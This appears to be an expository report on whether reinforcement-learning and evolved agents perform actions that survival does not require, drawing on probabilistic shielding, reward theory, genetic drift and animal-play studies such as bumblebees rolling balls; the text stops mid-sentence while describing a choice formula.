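# Optional actions in learned and evolved agents: whether they arise and how to test for them

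## What makes an action optional

In computer science, an agent is a system that receives observations and selects actions, such as a simulated creature, a robot or a program built on a language model. Many agents can stop existing or stop running. For example, a simulated animal dies when its energy runs out, and a robot halts when its battery is flat. Much of what such an agent does keeps it going. An action is optional when the agent could have done something else and been as likely to survive. Whether agents shaped by learning or evolution ever perform optional actions is partly an empirical question. It is harder to determine whether any of those actions count as the agent's own choice.

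Even the empirical part is difficult, because an observer sees behaviour and has to infer need. Primatologists who draw up time budgets divide rest into enforced resting time, which the animal needs for digestion, shelter or temperature control, and uncommitted time, which it could spend on something more urgent. *Time Constraints Do Not Limit Group Size in Arboreal Guenons* relies on a comparison of 83 primate species in which the share of leaves in the diet, the mean annual temperature and the variation in temperature best predicted enforced resting time. An observer can mistake this needed rest for idleness, because a monkey digesting leaves looks the same as one with nothing to do. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a busy forager may be collecting food it doesn't need.

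### How agents come by their behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes and remembers into actions. Two families of methods produce most of the policies relevant to this report.

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) describes reinforcement learning as learning to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. The agent observes the state of its world and acts, then the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the mapping, called the policy, so that actions leading to more reward become more likely, even when the reward arrives many steps later. Researchers compare actions by their action value Q(s,a), which is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, usually with later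 rewards weighted less.

Evolutionary search works on a population of agents. The experimenter scores each agent on some measure, called fitness, and copies the high scorers into the next generation with small random changes. Natural selection has no experimenter, so it relies on other conditions. According to *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology* by McNamara, Houston and Collins, it needs an environment like the one the ancestors faced and a trait that is inherited, varies, and affects the number of surviving offspring.

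McNamara and colleagues also distinguish an act's mechanism from its function. A vole stays under cover when a hawk is overhead because it is frightened (the mechanism), and voles have this fear because frightened voles left more offspring (the function). Similarly, in artificial agents, reward or fitness explains why a policy exists, while events inside the agent explain why it took a particular action at a particular moment.

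### Need as a difference in the odds of survival

To call an action necessary for survival, we first have to define survival. The usual approach goes back to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who represented an organism's vital quantities (its essential variables) as a point that must stay inside a bounded region. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, define death as the moment when that point reaches the boundary while still moving outwards. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) applies the same idea to a reinforcement learner whose body has, say, a water level and an energy level. The learner is alive as long as both stay within a viability zone.

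The investigator partly decides where the boundary between necessary and optional actions lies. In the framework of *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), the scientist analysing the system sets the viability function, which measures how well the system keeps itself in existence. A delivery robot might count as surviving while its battery lasts or while its owner keeps it in service, and different actions would be necessary in each case.

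With survival settled, let W(s,a) be the best achievable probability of surviving over some stated stretch of time, given that the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Choose a tolerance ε, a difference in survival odds too small to care about. Then:

- action a is necessary in state s if W(s,a) > W(s,b) + ε for every alternative b;
- action a is optional in state s if W(s,b) ≥ W(s,a) − ε for at least one alternative b.

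Engineers already compute this quantity for a different purpose. A shield is a program that blocks a learning agent's dangerous actions before they reach the environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) assigns each action the maximal probability of staying safe for the next h steps, and counts an action as unsafe if its probability falls short of the best available by more than a threshold. If such a shield leaves the agent only one action, that action is necessary in the sense just defined, and if it leaves two or more, each is optional. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), a single setting adjusts how much the shield blocks, from everything but the safest actions to nothing at all. Here too, an action with even the slightest advantage over the rest is necessary when the tolerance is zero, and no action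 is ever necessary when it is one.

Under this definition, an optional action can be harmful. Walking off a cliff is optional because the agent has better alternatives. Whether an action is optional also depends on how it is described. If two bushes carry equally good berries, eating from the left one is optional and so is eating from the right one, but a starving animal must eat from one of them.

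### A forager with energy to spare

A simulated forager uses 1 unit of energy on every step, gains 3 units on each step it spends foraging, and dies when its energy reaches zero. One foraging step replaces the energy used over three steps, so in the long run the agent must forage on at least one step in three. The other two steps are slack, meaning time or energy left over once the agent has met its survival needs. It can rest, wander or push pebbles about on those steps, and its energy balance is the same as long as none of these actions uses extra energy.

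Suppose the agent has 1 unit of energy left. Foraging takes it to 3, and anything else takes it to 0. W is 1 for foraging and 0 for every alternative, so foraging is necessary. With 5 units left, foraging takes it to 7 and resting takes it to 4, from which it can still forage later. Both actions have a W of 1, so foraging is optional. The agent makes the same movements when it forages in either case, and only its energy level differs.

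Whether an action is optional can depend on the time horizon. Suppose that after the present step night falls and there is no food for six steps. A forager with 5 units that forages now enters the night with 7 and comes out with 1. If it rests now, it enters with 4 and dies on the fourth step of the night. Foraging is therefore optional over the next four steps, counting the present one, but necessary over seven. McNamara and colleagues describe a real bird's day in these terms, since the bird has to avoid starving in daylight and also reach dusk with enough reserves to last until dawn. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes agents with short-term survival preferences, which maximise their chance of surviving the next step, from agents with long-term preferences, which maximise their chance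 of reaching the end of the horizon.

Suppose that foraging in the world without nights succeeds only nine times in ten. With 2 units left, a forager that forages at once dies within two steps only if it fails twice, so its chance of surviving is 0.99. If it rests first, it must succeed on the next step, so its chance is 0.90. Foraging is therefore necessary at a tolerance of 0.05 but optional at 0.10. Even with 5 units, foraging now gives a better chance of lasting five steps than resting now does (0.99999 against 0.9999), so with a tolerance of zero the forager would have to keep foraging. The tolerance must be above zero in any world with chance in it, but nothing in that world determines its value.

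Small tolerated risks also add up. If a pastime lowers the forager's chance of survival by 4 percentage points each time, a tolerance of 0.05 permits it, but after twenty rounds the forager has about a 44% chance of being alive. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can both hold total risk under a limit and leave every safe policy unrestricted. Their proof uses a fork at which chance sends the agent to one of two places, each offering a fatal act and a safe one, with a limit of one half on the probability of disaster. A policy that takes the fatal act in only one place stays within the limit, but taking it in both makes disaster certain. Whether the act is tolerable in one place therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other, which the shield never observes. An experimenter who labels actions optional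 one at a time should also total the risk over the whole run.

W also assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, which real agents often don't do. Milani Fard and Pineau designed software that offers doctors several nearly equivalent treatments, and they required the result to stay close to the best even if the doctor always picked the worst treatment on the list. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compute the survival probability for a given policy, good or bad. By either measure, a clumsy forager may have much less slack than W suggests, though W is still the right quantity for deciding what survival requires.

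If an agent will die whatever it does, W is zero for every action, so every action is formally optional even though the agent has no slack. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, simulated a minimal metabolism, a chemical that makes more of itself out of food and also decays. With food held at a concentration of 1.4, the chemical sustains itself only above a concentration of about 1.76. With food below about 1.09, no concentration of the chemical is enough. They used these results to divide the living states into three regions. In the viable region, the system will live if nothing changes, so it need not act. In the precarious region, it will die unless it gets more food, and in the terminal region, it will die whatever happens.

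Looking for optional behaviour only in states where W is already high avoids this problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of standard in a similar way. Its shield normally allows any action that keeps the chance of a safe run above a fixed floor. If no action meets that floor, it allows actions close to the safest available.

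In a small simulated world, a computer can calculate W directly. In other settings, the investigator has to intervene. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) does this with a forager that uses a sensor to steer towards food. It adds noise to the sensor and measures how the agent's expected lifetime changes, in units of how long the agent would last on a full store with no food coming in. The loss in expected lifetime measures how much the forager needed to sense correctly. An action can be tested the same way, by preventing it, leaving the agent free to do anything else, and checking whether more agents die.

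### Four properties that come apart

Finding that survival did not require an action does not show that the agent did it for its own reasons. Four properties are distinct here: the action was not needed for survival, it was not rewarded in training, it was caused from within the agent, and the agent chose it.

The action with the highest expected reward can differ from the one that gives an agent the best chance of survival. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant talking to a user with limited patience, which they model as a budget of 10 points. The conversation ends if the budget reaches zero. Asking the user for more detail gains 1 point for certain. A deeply detailed answer gains 10 points with probability 0.95, and otherwise annoys the user enough to end the conversation. The survival probability is therefore 1 for asking and 0.95 for the detailed answer. With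 one round left, the expected gain is 1 point for asking and 9 for the detailed answer, since the assistant can lose no more than the 10 points it has. An assistant that maximises reward therefore gives the detailed answer, even though asking is safer.

Selection can also favour actions that an animal doesn't need for survival. In the model in *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, animals put the time they don't spend foraging into reproduction, for instance into courting mates, which raises their fitness. So an action can be optional even when training or evolution shaped the agent to do it.

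An action is caused from within when the mechanism that produces it is inside the agent. A clock's hands meet this standard because the clock's own parts move them, unlike a leaf blown by the wind. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) sets a stricter standard for control. He requires that the mechanism belong to the agent, and argues that the agent makes it its own by learning. Neither standard depends on whether the agent needs to act. When the forager with 1 unit left eats because an internal signal registers hunger, the cause is inside it, but the action is as necessary as an action can be.

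Suppose the forager has 5 units and a random number generator that occasionally jerks one of its legs. The twitch is unnecessary, unrewarded and internally generated, so it has the first three properties. It is still not a choice, because nothing in the forager compared the twitch with an alternative or could have stopped it. An agent chooses an action only if it had alternatives and some process under its control settled on one of them. This is narrower than the technical sense in which reinforcement learning researchers say that every policy "selects" actions, which would also cover a coin toss. Authors disagree about what sort of process is required. An action can also be both chosen and necessary, as when someone on hunger strike decides to eat again.

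Volition is the capacity to choose and control one's own actions. In *Assessing Machine Volition*, Chadderdon prefers this word to "free will", which readers easily take to mean that people start chains of events without being caused to do so. That belief discourages people from looking for the mechanism. Chadderdon is a compatibilist, meaning that he thinks real choice can exist in a universe where earlier events determine later ones, but his method of rating systems does not depend on this view. Räz's argument also mostly avoids the dispute over determinism. His example is a simple learning program that moves between memories by chance, and it could run on a deterministic or an indeterministic machine.

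The tests for optional action also need not depend on whether the agent could have done otherwise, given exactly the same past and laws of nature. To find W, an experimenter swaps one action for another in a model, or blocks an action in a live agent, and records which agents survive. This requires only that the experimenter can make the change. When a forager has 5 units left, W is 1 for both resting and foraging, even if its program fixes every step in advance.

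## What reward learning and natural selection leave open

One objection is that trained and evolved agents can't have optional actions, because training keeps whatever raises reward and evolution keeps whatever raises fitness. Everything such an agent does must then serve one or the other, including what looks like idling or play. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) is the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, and gives the example of a squirrel that acts so as to eat as much food as it can. If the squirrel spends ten minutes chasing another squirrel round a tree, this hypothesis would lead us to look for a way the chase helps it get food.

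Strictly speaking, the objection does not apply to the definition of an optional action, because that definition concerns survival, not reward. But if the objection were right, reward or fitness would still determine every action that survival left open.

### Any behaviour maximises some reward

The objection is empty if any reward function is allowed. For example, a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. If a reward function gives 1 whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise, the policy gets the maximum reward on every step, so it is optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved that every policy in every environment of the standard kind is optimal for some reward function, using 0 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. If the policy is deterministic, this construction makes it the only optimal one.

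Every possible behaviour maximises some reward, so saying that an agent maximises a reward does not explain its behaviour. For example, a forager that walks in circles until it starves maximises a reward for walking in circles.

The claim that some reward function matches how an agent would rank all its possible policies is stronger, because some rankings fit no reward function. Skalse and colleagues worked through a world with two states, where the agent chooses its next state at each step. Its four deterministic policies are to always go to the first state, always go to the second, always stay put, or always switch. No reward function ranks both staying and switching above both of the others, because in their set-up the average value of the two "always go to" policies is a weighted average of the values of staying and switching. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings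 of these policies. However, an observer who watches one trained agent sees only one policy, and some reward function always fits a single policy.

The objection therefore has to be about the reward the experimenter actually used, or the fitness that determined which agents left copies. That version of the objection can be false, and whether it is false depends on the reward.

### Two rewards for the same forager

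The forager described earlier uses 1 unit of energy a step and gains 3 when it forages. If its reward is the food it collects and its store has no upper limit, foraging always adds 3 and resting adds nothing, so the best policy forages on every step. The forager has plenty of slack but uses all of it to forage more. Most of its foraging is therefore optional, but an observer would never see it do anything else.

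Now suppose the reward is 1 for each step the forager is alive. With 5 units in store, foraging, resting and pushing a pebble all have the same value, because none of them shortens its life. Their values differ only when the store runs low. An agent can learn to survive from this kind of reward alone. *On Reward Function for Survival* trained a grid-world agent, which could move in four directions or eat, only on survival rewards, and the agent's median lifetime grew during training.

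However, exact ties disappear once foraging can fail, and an agent that maximises survival will act on the slightest advantage. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated several such agents. One was a mouse that earned a reward of 1 for each step it survived while a cat chased it. To free the food source, the mouse led the cat round an obstacle, and up to 90% of its circuits went clockwise, even though the experimenters had mixed random actions into its behaviour. Another agent balanced a pole on a cart and stayed alive as long as the pole leaned less than 36 degrees. It could have swung the pole about within that range, but it kept it close to upright, as far as possible from the fatal angle. Nothing in these agents' reward corresponded to the investigator's tolerance ε.

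The same researchers also built agents that are rewarded for the entropy of their actions, which is high when an agent's next action is hard to predict and zero when it is certain. The value of a state is the total entropy of the actions that follow, with later actions weighted less, plus, optionally, the entropy of the states those actions lead to. A dead agent can only stay dead, so its entropy is zero, and these agents therefore avoid death without any reward for being alive. In an arena of four rooms with food in the corners, the entropy-seeking agent roamed through all four rooms when it had energy to spare and went to the food with little or no variation when its energy was low. A comparison agent whose reward was food spent most of its time beside one food source.

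The roaming closely resembles optional behaviour, and the agent did not need it to survive. But the agent was rewarded for roaming, so the experiment is not evidence of unrewarded action. It does show that a reward can favour variety without favouring any particular act. When the agent has a full store and is far from walls and danger, a step to the left yields about as much reward as a step to the right.

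### How ties are broken

When two actions tie for best, the agent's program still has to output one of them. It might take whichever comes first in its list, or draw at random. A common method is softmax selection, which gives every action a chance that grows with its value:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/T)

Here Q(a) is the action value and T is a temperature that the experimenter sets. Suppose foraging and resting are each worth 1 and walking off a cliff is worth 0. At a temperature of 0.25, the exponentials are about 54.6, 54.6 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. The entropy, −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), is about 1.07 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit of a fair coin. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this kind of policy Boltzmann-rational.

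At a temperature of 1, the same values give roughly 42%, 42% and 16%, and the entropy rises to 1.47 bits. The agent now walks off the cliff about one time in six, although its estimate of the cliff's value has not changed. Softmax gives some probability to worse actions as well as to tied ones, so random-looking behaviour from such an agent is weak evidence that it had no better action available.

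An agent that uses no energy to move has no reason to stand still. "Do nothing" is one of its possible actions, and if it is worth the same as the others, the agent will jitter. Animals use energy whenever they move, so moving and resting are seldom worth exactly the same to them.

Training can also break a tie before the agent acts. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analysed how three methods of training language models to reason affect the probabilities of two equally correct solutions. With STaR, the solution that starts out more likely becomes even more likely until it displaces the other. DPO pushes the two towards equal probability. GRPO in theory leaves their ratio unchanged, but nothing corrects changes to it, so it drifts with the random mix of answers sampled in each training batch.

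Where the ratio does hold, old habits survive training. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, for an idealised learner, that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. Say a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers the rest. If training removes all the wrong answers, the two correct ones end at 75% and 25%, even though both earn the same reward. Simple policy-gradient learners can be even more lopsided. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they may keep reinforcing early choices until they hardly try anything else, and programmers often add a bonus for entropy to prevent this.

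These results answer part of the objection. Several actions can earn the same reward, and the agent can then come to prefer one of them because of its starting point or by chance. That preference is optional in the sense that the reward doesn't require it, but nothing so far shows that the agent chose it.

### Whether indifference amounts to freedom

*Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rehn, 2021) proposes that this kind of openness is what people ordinarily mean by freedom. Rehn converts an agent's estimated action values into probabilities with softmax, takes their entropy in bits, and calls the result "value freedom". It is high when the agent expects its options to turn out about equally well. It can be high even if the agent doesn't act randomly, because the calculation uses only the agent's estimates.

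Rehn compares two scenes. In the first, you are sitting on a lawn and someone invites you to raise your left arm if you like. In the second, you are standing at the edge of a cliff and someone threatens to push you off unless you raise it. On the lawn, both options are worth the same, so the choice has 1 bit of entropy. If the threat makes raising the arm 99% likely, the entropy falls to about 0.1 bits. Determinism is either true in both scenes or false in both, so it can't explain why the first seems freer. Rehn also cites evidence that lay people see a person who is indifferent to the consequences of a choice as maximally free.

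The measure reflects a real feature of coercion (and of bribery, since a very large reward lowers it just as a threat does). But it has problems as an account of choice, several of which Rehn concedes. Splitting one action into two with the same result raises the entropy without giving the agent a new alternative, so Rehn adds that the agent must see the outcomes as different. Softmax also depends on the units of value. At a temperature of 1, two options worth 1.00 and 1.05 euros give almost exactly 1 bit, but in cents they are worth 100 and 105 and give 0.06 bits. Rehn sets this problem aside. A choice between plague and cholera also scores as high as a choice between two good dinners. Similarly, the forager that will die whatever it does has maximal value freedom, because all its options are equally worthless.

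Rehn's hardest case is a diner who settles on meatballs and is then annoyed when the waiter recommends the herring. The diner feels free but has a definite preference. Rehn replies that the dinner matters little, and that the diner remembers having had no preference when the menu arrived. That may be true of dinner, but it is less convincing for someone who has thought for a month about a job offer and is now certain. Her value freedom is close to zero, even though most people would count the decision as one of her freest. Conversely, the forager's random leg twitch was not a choice, yet it scores a full bit of value freedom if twitching and not twitching have equal value.

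Measuring entropy on a trained model's outputs, rather than on estimated values, has a further problem, because the result also depends on how the model was run and trained. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) traces some of the change in entropy during training to the rule used to sample the model's outputs. In a two-billion-parameter model, entropy drifted when that rule excluded unlikely outputs, and the drift disappeared when it sampled from the full distribution. *ENVS* (2026) compared versions of a computer-use agent in 54 situations held out from training. Action entropy was lower than the original model's in the version trained by reinforcement learning and higher in the version trained on collected examples. It would be odd to infer from this that the two kinds of training had changed how much freedom the agent had.

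Value freedom is better understood as a measure of how little the agent expects to lose by doing something else. It is similar to slack, but measures loss in reward rather than survival. The two measures can disagree. For example, the food-maximising forager with a full store has low value freedom at any modest temperature, but nearly everything it does is optional.

### How evolution produces actions that survival does not need

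In evolution, an action that survival does not need can spread or persist by at least three routes.

The first is genetic drift, which is change in a population through luck in who leaves offspring. *Structural Drift* (2010) describes it as a random walk that stops when a variant has vanished or taken over. In a population of N individuals that each carry one copy of a gene, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of taking over. A harmful variant has nearly the same chance if it reduces fitness by a fraction much smaller than 1/N. If N = 100, a neutral habit spreads to everyone 1% of the time. By Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a habit that reduces fitness by 0.1% still spreads to everyone about 0.9% of the time, but one that reduces it by 5% does so only about once in 200,000 attempts. Small populations can therefore accumulate pointless habits that large ones would lose.

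Drift matters when interpreting experiments because simulated populations are often small. As *Fitness Uniform Optimization* points out, a finite population without enough mutation will eventually converge on a single genome even when no selection acts on it. So a habit shared by every agent at the end of a run is not enough to show that the habit was useful. The experimenter has to repeat the run and see whether the habit comes back.

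Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found that the noise in reinforcement learning follows an equation of the same type as the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift, with batch size in the role of population size. The match is less exact when each generation of models learns from the outputs of the last. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that an image model lost its rarer outputs faster than expected from drift alone, while models that generate sequences lost them more slowly and also kept spurious ones.

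An action can also be a by-product of a mechanism that selection favoured for something else, in which case the action needs no advantage of its own. Suppose foragers evolve to approach anything red because the berries are red. A well-fed forager may then walk over to a red pebble and push it around. The mechanism still benefits foragers overall because it leads them to berries, and the drawbacks of a mechanism that told pebbles from berries might outweigh the benefit of ignoring pebbles.

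Training also has by-products. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating action values and mostly taking the action with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single learning update changed the top-rated action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the top-rated action in about 5% of states. Most switches were between actions that were not equivalent, so ties don't explain them. The most likely cause is that each update to a deep network, made from a small sample of experience, also changes its estimates for states outside that sample.

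The agents were not rewarded for this churn, but it helped them learn. They still learned well in many games with deliberate random exploration switched off, because the constant switching led them to try different things. When the researchers also removed most of the churn, performance often collapsed. So the fact that an action helps an agent does not prove that training or selection favoured it for that reason.

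### Exploration as a delayed benefit

The remaining possibility is that an action has a delayed benefit. It may bring a loss at first, so that an observer with a short horizon records it as waste. Suppose a known food patch always yields 0.5 units a visit. An unknown patch always yields either 1 unit, with probability 0.3, or 0.2 units, with probability 0.7, and one visit is enough to find out which.

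With one step left, trying the unknown patch yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average, which is less than the known patch's 0.5. With ten steps left, the first visit still yields 0.44, but the agent can then stay if the patch is good and go back to the known one if not. That yields an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on each of the nine remaining steps. The total is 0.44 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.29, against 5 for never trying. Trying the unknown patch loses 0.06 on the first step and gains 0.15 on each later step, so it is the better choice even with only two steps left.

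Whether the trial is also optional depends on what the agent needs. If it burns 0.3 units a step, the known patch can keep it alive indefinitely, and any store above 0.1 covers one bad visit. The agent can then survive whether or not it explores, even though exploring brings in more food. But if the known patch will fail next winter, finding another may be the only way to survive, which would make the trial necessary over a long enough period. An investigator therefore has to follow the agents long enough to detect such a delayed effect before calling exploration or play optional.

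Rehn suggests that people evolved a preference for value freedom because it signals a chance to explore at low risk. When options look about equal, an agent loses little by trying a less familiar one. The loss is indeed small in the patches, only 0.06, but value freedom there is higher when exploring is less useful. With one step left, the two options are almost equal and value freedom is about 1 bit at a temperature of 1, yet the agent has no time left to use what it discovers. With ten steps left, exploring is worth much more than staying, and value freedom falls to 0.75 bits. Rehn's suggestion works best for an agent whose estimates leave out the value of what it might learn. Curiosity algorithms add this value as an extra reward.

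### From a motive to a single act

Exploration, play and pebble-pushing often trace back to selection, and a defender of the original objection might insist that they always do. But that origin doesn't make each action necessary, because necessity, as defined here, is a property of one action in one state, whatever the history of the motive. Suppose foragers take an interest in unfamiliar things because, over thousands of generations, those that did so left more offspring. Then the interest was beneficial on average, but a forager with a full store may still have had no need to turn over a particular stone.

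The defender might answer that any mechanism that uses few resources would produce the useless investigations along with the useful ones. This may well be true, and it would explain why the useless ones persist. But it concerns which mechanisms evolution could have built. A forager that has the mechanism can still leave the stone alone on one occasion without becoming more likely to die.

Economists have had a similar argument about people. *Reward is not enough* (2022), a critique of Silver and colleagues, cites Amartya Sen's attack on the idea that rational behaviour means "self-interest in each act". A disposition can serve someone's interests over a lifetime even if some of the acts it produces do not.

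The objection still applies to stronger claims than the one at issue. If the actual reward covers everything an agent can do, as food does for the forager with an unlimited store, then all the agent's optional acts are rewarded. And a forager interested in unfamiliar things could turn the stone over by reflex, or it could weigh that interest against resting. It would turn over the same number of stones either way, so telling the two apart takes an experiment that changes what the forager stands to gain or lose.

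## Tests taken from the study of animals

Biologists can't ask an animal why it turned over a stone, so they have had to find something to measure. For decades, people identified play by judging whether the animal was having fun, as Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) note in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*. This is easy enough with a dog, because dogs play much as people do, but it is hard to know what fun looks like in a turtle.

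*The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* (Burghardt, 2010) uses five criteria for play. A behaviour has to meet all five, each in at least one respect, before Burghardt would confidently call it play. Pleasure can help a behaviour qualify, but it isn't required, because it is hard to detect in animals very different from us.

### Five criteria for play

The first criterion is that the behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs, meaning that some part of it, or the object involved, contributes nothing to current survival. For example, a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington grabbed old shoes and boxes and shook them, but didn't try to eat them. This criterion is narrower than being optional. A well-fed forager that keeps foraging is doing something optional, but it doesn't meet the criterion because it still gets food. In a simulated agent, the blocking test for need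 can also check this criterion. Pushing a pebble would meet it if an agent made to rest instead had as much energy and lived as long.

The behaviour must also be spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or autotelic (done for its own sake). Any one of these is enough, so this is the loosest of the five criteria. Even a random twitch is arguably spontaneous, though an intentional act requires much more. In a simulated agent, the experimenter can check that the action earned no external reward, then put the pebbles behind a door that takes 1 unit of energy to open. If the agent learns to open it, access to the pebbles has value for it. This result is to be expected if the programmer included a reward for novelty.

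Third, play differs in form from the serious version of the behaviour. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, it may appear unusually early in life, or the animal may change the order of the movements or their target. The experimenter could record an agent's movements while it forages and while it pushes pebbles, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. This test works poorly for a grid-world agent that can only move and eat, since it has few ways to vary its behaviour.

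Play is also repeated, which excludes accidents, but not in a rigid form, which excludes the pacing of caged animals. The entropy of the agent's action sequences would measure how much the repetitions vary. If the agent always circles a pebble the same way, the entropy is zero, and if it uses four routes equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. But randomness in the agent's action selection can inflate the entropy, and an agent with no randomness and no memory will eventually repeat itself exactly in a world that doesn't change.

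Finally, play begins when the animal is fed, healthy, and neither under serious stress nor strongly drawn to another activity, such as mating. Mild stress, including boredom, may encourage play. In a simulation, the experimenter can record the agent's energy and its distance from any predator at the start of each bout, then lower the energy and see whether the bouts stop.

An action can meet these criteria and still be useful in the long run. Burghardt counts an infant learning to walk as play, along with doodling and gourmet cooking.

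### Bumblebees rolling balls

The best-known recent use of the criteria is *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022), which followed up a chance observation. Researchers had trained bumblebees to roll balls for a reward, and between experiments they left some balls in the tunnel between the nest and the food. The bees often walked over the balls and rolled them, even though they had room to go round. The study tested whether this was play.

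Researchers gave 45 tagged bees a clear path from the nest to an unlimited supply of sugar solution and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor lay on the other. Over 18 days, at three hours a day, the bees rolled balls 910 times, with one bee accounting for 117 of the rolls. A roll counted only if the bee had approached the ball head-on, climbed onto it and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often (118 visits to the loose balls and 99 to the fixed ones). Afterwards they made 1,467 visits to the loose balls and 952 to the fixed ones.

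The researchers considered three useful things that the bees might have been doing:

- Looking for food. The balls never provided any, and no bee bit one or extended its proboscis towards it. Rolling was most common at three to seven days of age and then declined, while the females' foraging continued to increase.
- Clearing clutter. The balls were outside the nest and didn't block the path. Bees rolled them in various directions, including towards the path, and often kept rolling after reaching a wall.
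- Mating. The males rolled balls 330 times without ever showing their genitalia, as they do when mating. The researchers saw 16 mating attempts, all with female bees.

In a further experiment, bees that were at most three days old at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, against 4 for bees more than ten days old, so the early peak was not just due to the balls being new. To test whether rolling was rewarding, the researchers in another experiment let 42 bees walk to their food through a yellow chamber and a blue one, in alternation, with balls in only one of them. When the bees later chose between the two chambers, both now empty, they favoured the colour they associated with balls. A preference this strong would occur about 2.6% of the time if the balls had made no difference.

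Refractor reports that Burghardt told *Science*, "I think this is a great paper." Galpayage Dona and colleagues say they can't rule out that the bees rolled balls because captivity gave them too little to do, and they don't know whether bees play in the wild. They also suggest that rolling might train bees to handle flowers, in which case its benefit would come later. In the colour test, the chamber without balls was empty, so the bees may have liked having objects around, whether or not they could roll them. Their preference for loose balls over fixed ones in the first experiment makes this less likely.

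Even so, this is good evidence of an action that the bees didn't need at the time and that had some value to them. It is weaker evidence of choice, because a learning robot could behave the same way. If a programmer rewarded the robot for moving loose objects, and rewarded it less as it aged, it would roll balls, come to prefer the chamber where it had found them, and eventually roll them less. The bees' behavior therefore doesn't establish the lead author's claim, made to National Geographic, that bees are "not little robots that just respond to stimuli".

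### Variability under the control of its consequences

Neuringer and Jensen, in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* (2010), propose a test of volition itself. People expect voluntary acts to serve a purpose, which makes them predictable, but also expect them to be hard to predict. Neuringer and Jensen reconcile these expectations by arguing that an animal can learn how predictable to be. Their evidence comes from reinforcement, in which a consequence, such as food, makes an action more likely.

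In an experiment by Page and Neuringer, pigeons pecked eight times per trial, each time on either a left or a right key, which allows 256 sequences. A pigeon got food only if its sequence differed from those of the previous five trials. The birds came to vary their sequences widely and earned food on most trials. When the researchers then gave each bird food on the same trials as before, whatever it pecked, the birds tended to peck one key repeatedly. The timing and amount of food were the same in both conditions, so the birds must have varied their pecking because variation earned food.

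Grunow and Neuringer showed that this control can be quite precise. Four groups of rats made sequences of three responses on two levers and a key, giving 27 possibilities. In the strictest group, a sequence earned food only if it had made up no more than 3.7% of the sequences that rat had made, the share expected from random responding. In the most lenient group, the limit was 37%. The stricter the limit, the more varied the rats' behaviour. When food became scarcer, the strictest group varied less and the most lenient group varied more, so frustration at missing rewards can't explain the overall pattern.

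An animal could meet such a rule by remembering its recent sequences and avoiding them, or by behaving at random. To find out which, Neuringer made rats pause for up to 20 seconds between presses. Rats that had to repeat left-left-right-right made more errors as the pauses grew, presumably because they lost their place, but rats that had to vary their sequences did better with longer pauses. This suggests that the varying rats weren't relying on memory. Neuringer and Jensen still caution that nobody can prove a sequence is random, since it might fail the next test. The digits of pi, for example, look random even though a fixed rule generates them.

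On this account, behaviour is voluntary if it is directed at reinforcement and its consequences affect both what the animal does and how much its behaviour varies. The forager's random leg twitch would not count as voluntary, because it continues at the same rate whatever follows. But the account doesn't test whether an action is optional. Page and Neuringer's pigeons were working for food, and a starving pigeon could meet these conditions while doing what it needed to do to survive.

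Neuringer and Jensen also tested what looks voluntary to people. Participants watched dots on a screen choose repeatedly among three gambles, with a change of colour marking each win. The dots differed only in a number s in the formula that gave the probability of choosing each option:

P(i) = R_i^s / Σ_j R_j^s

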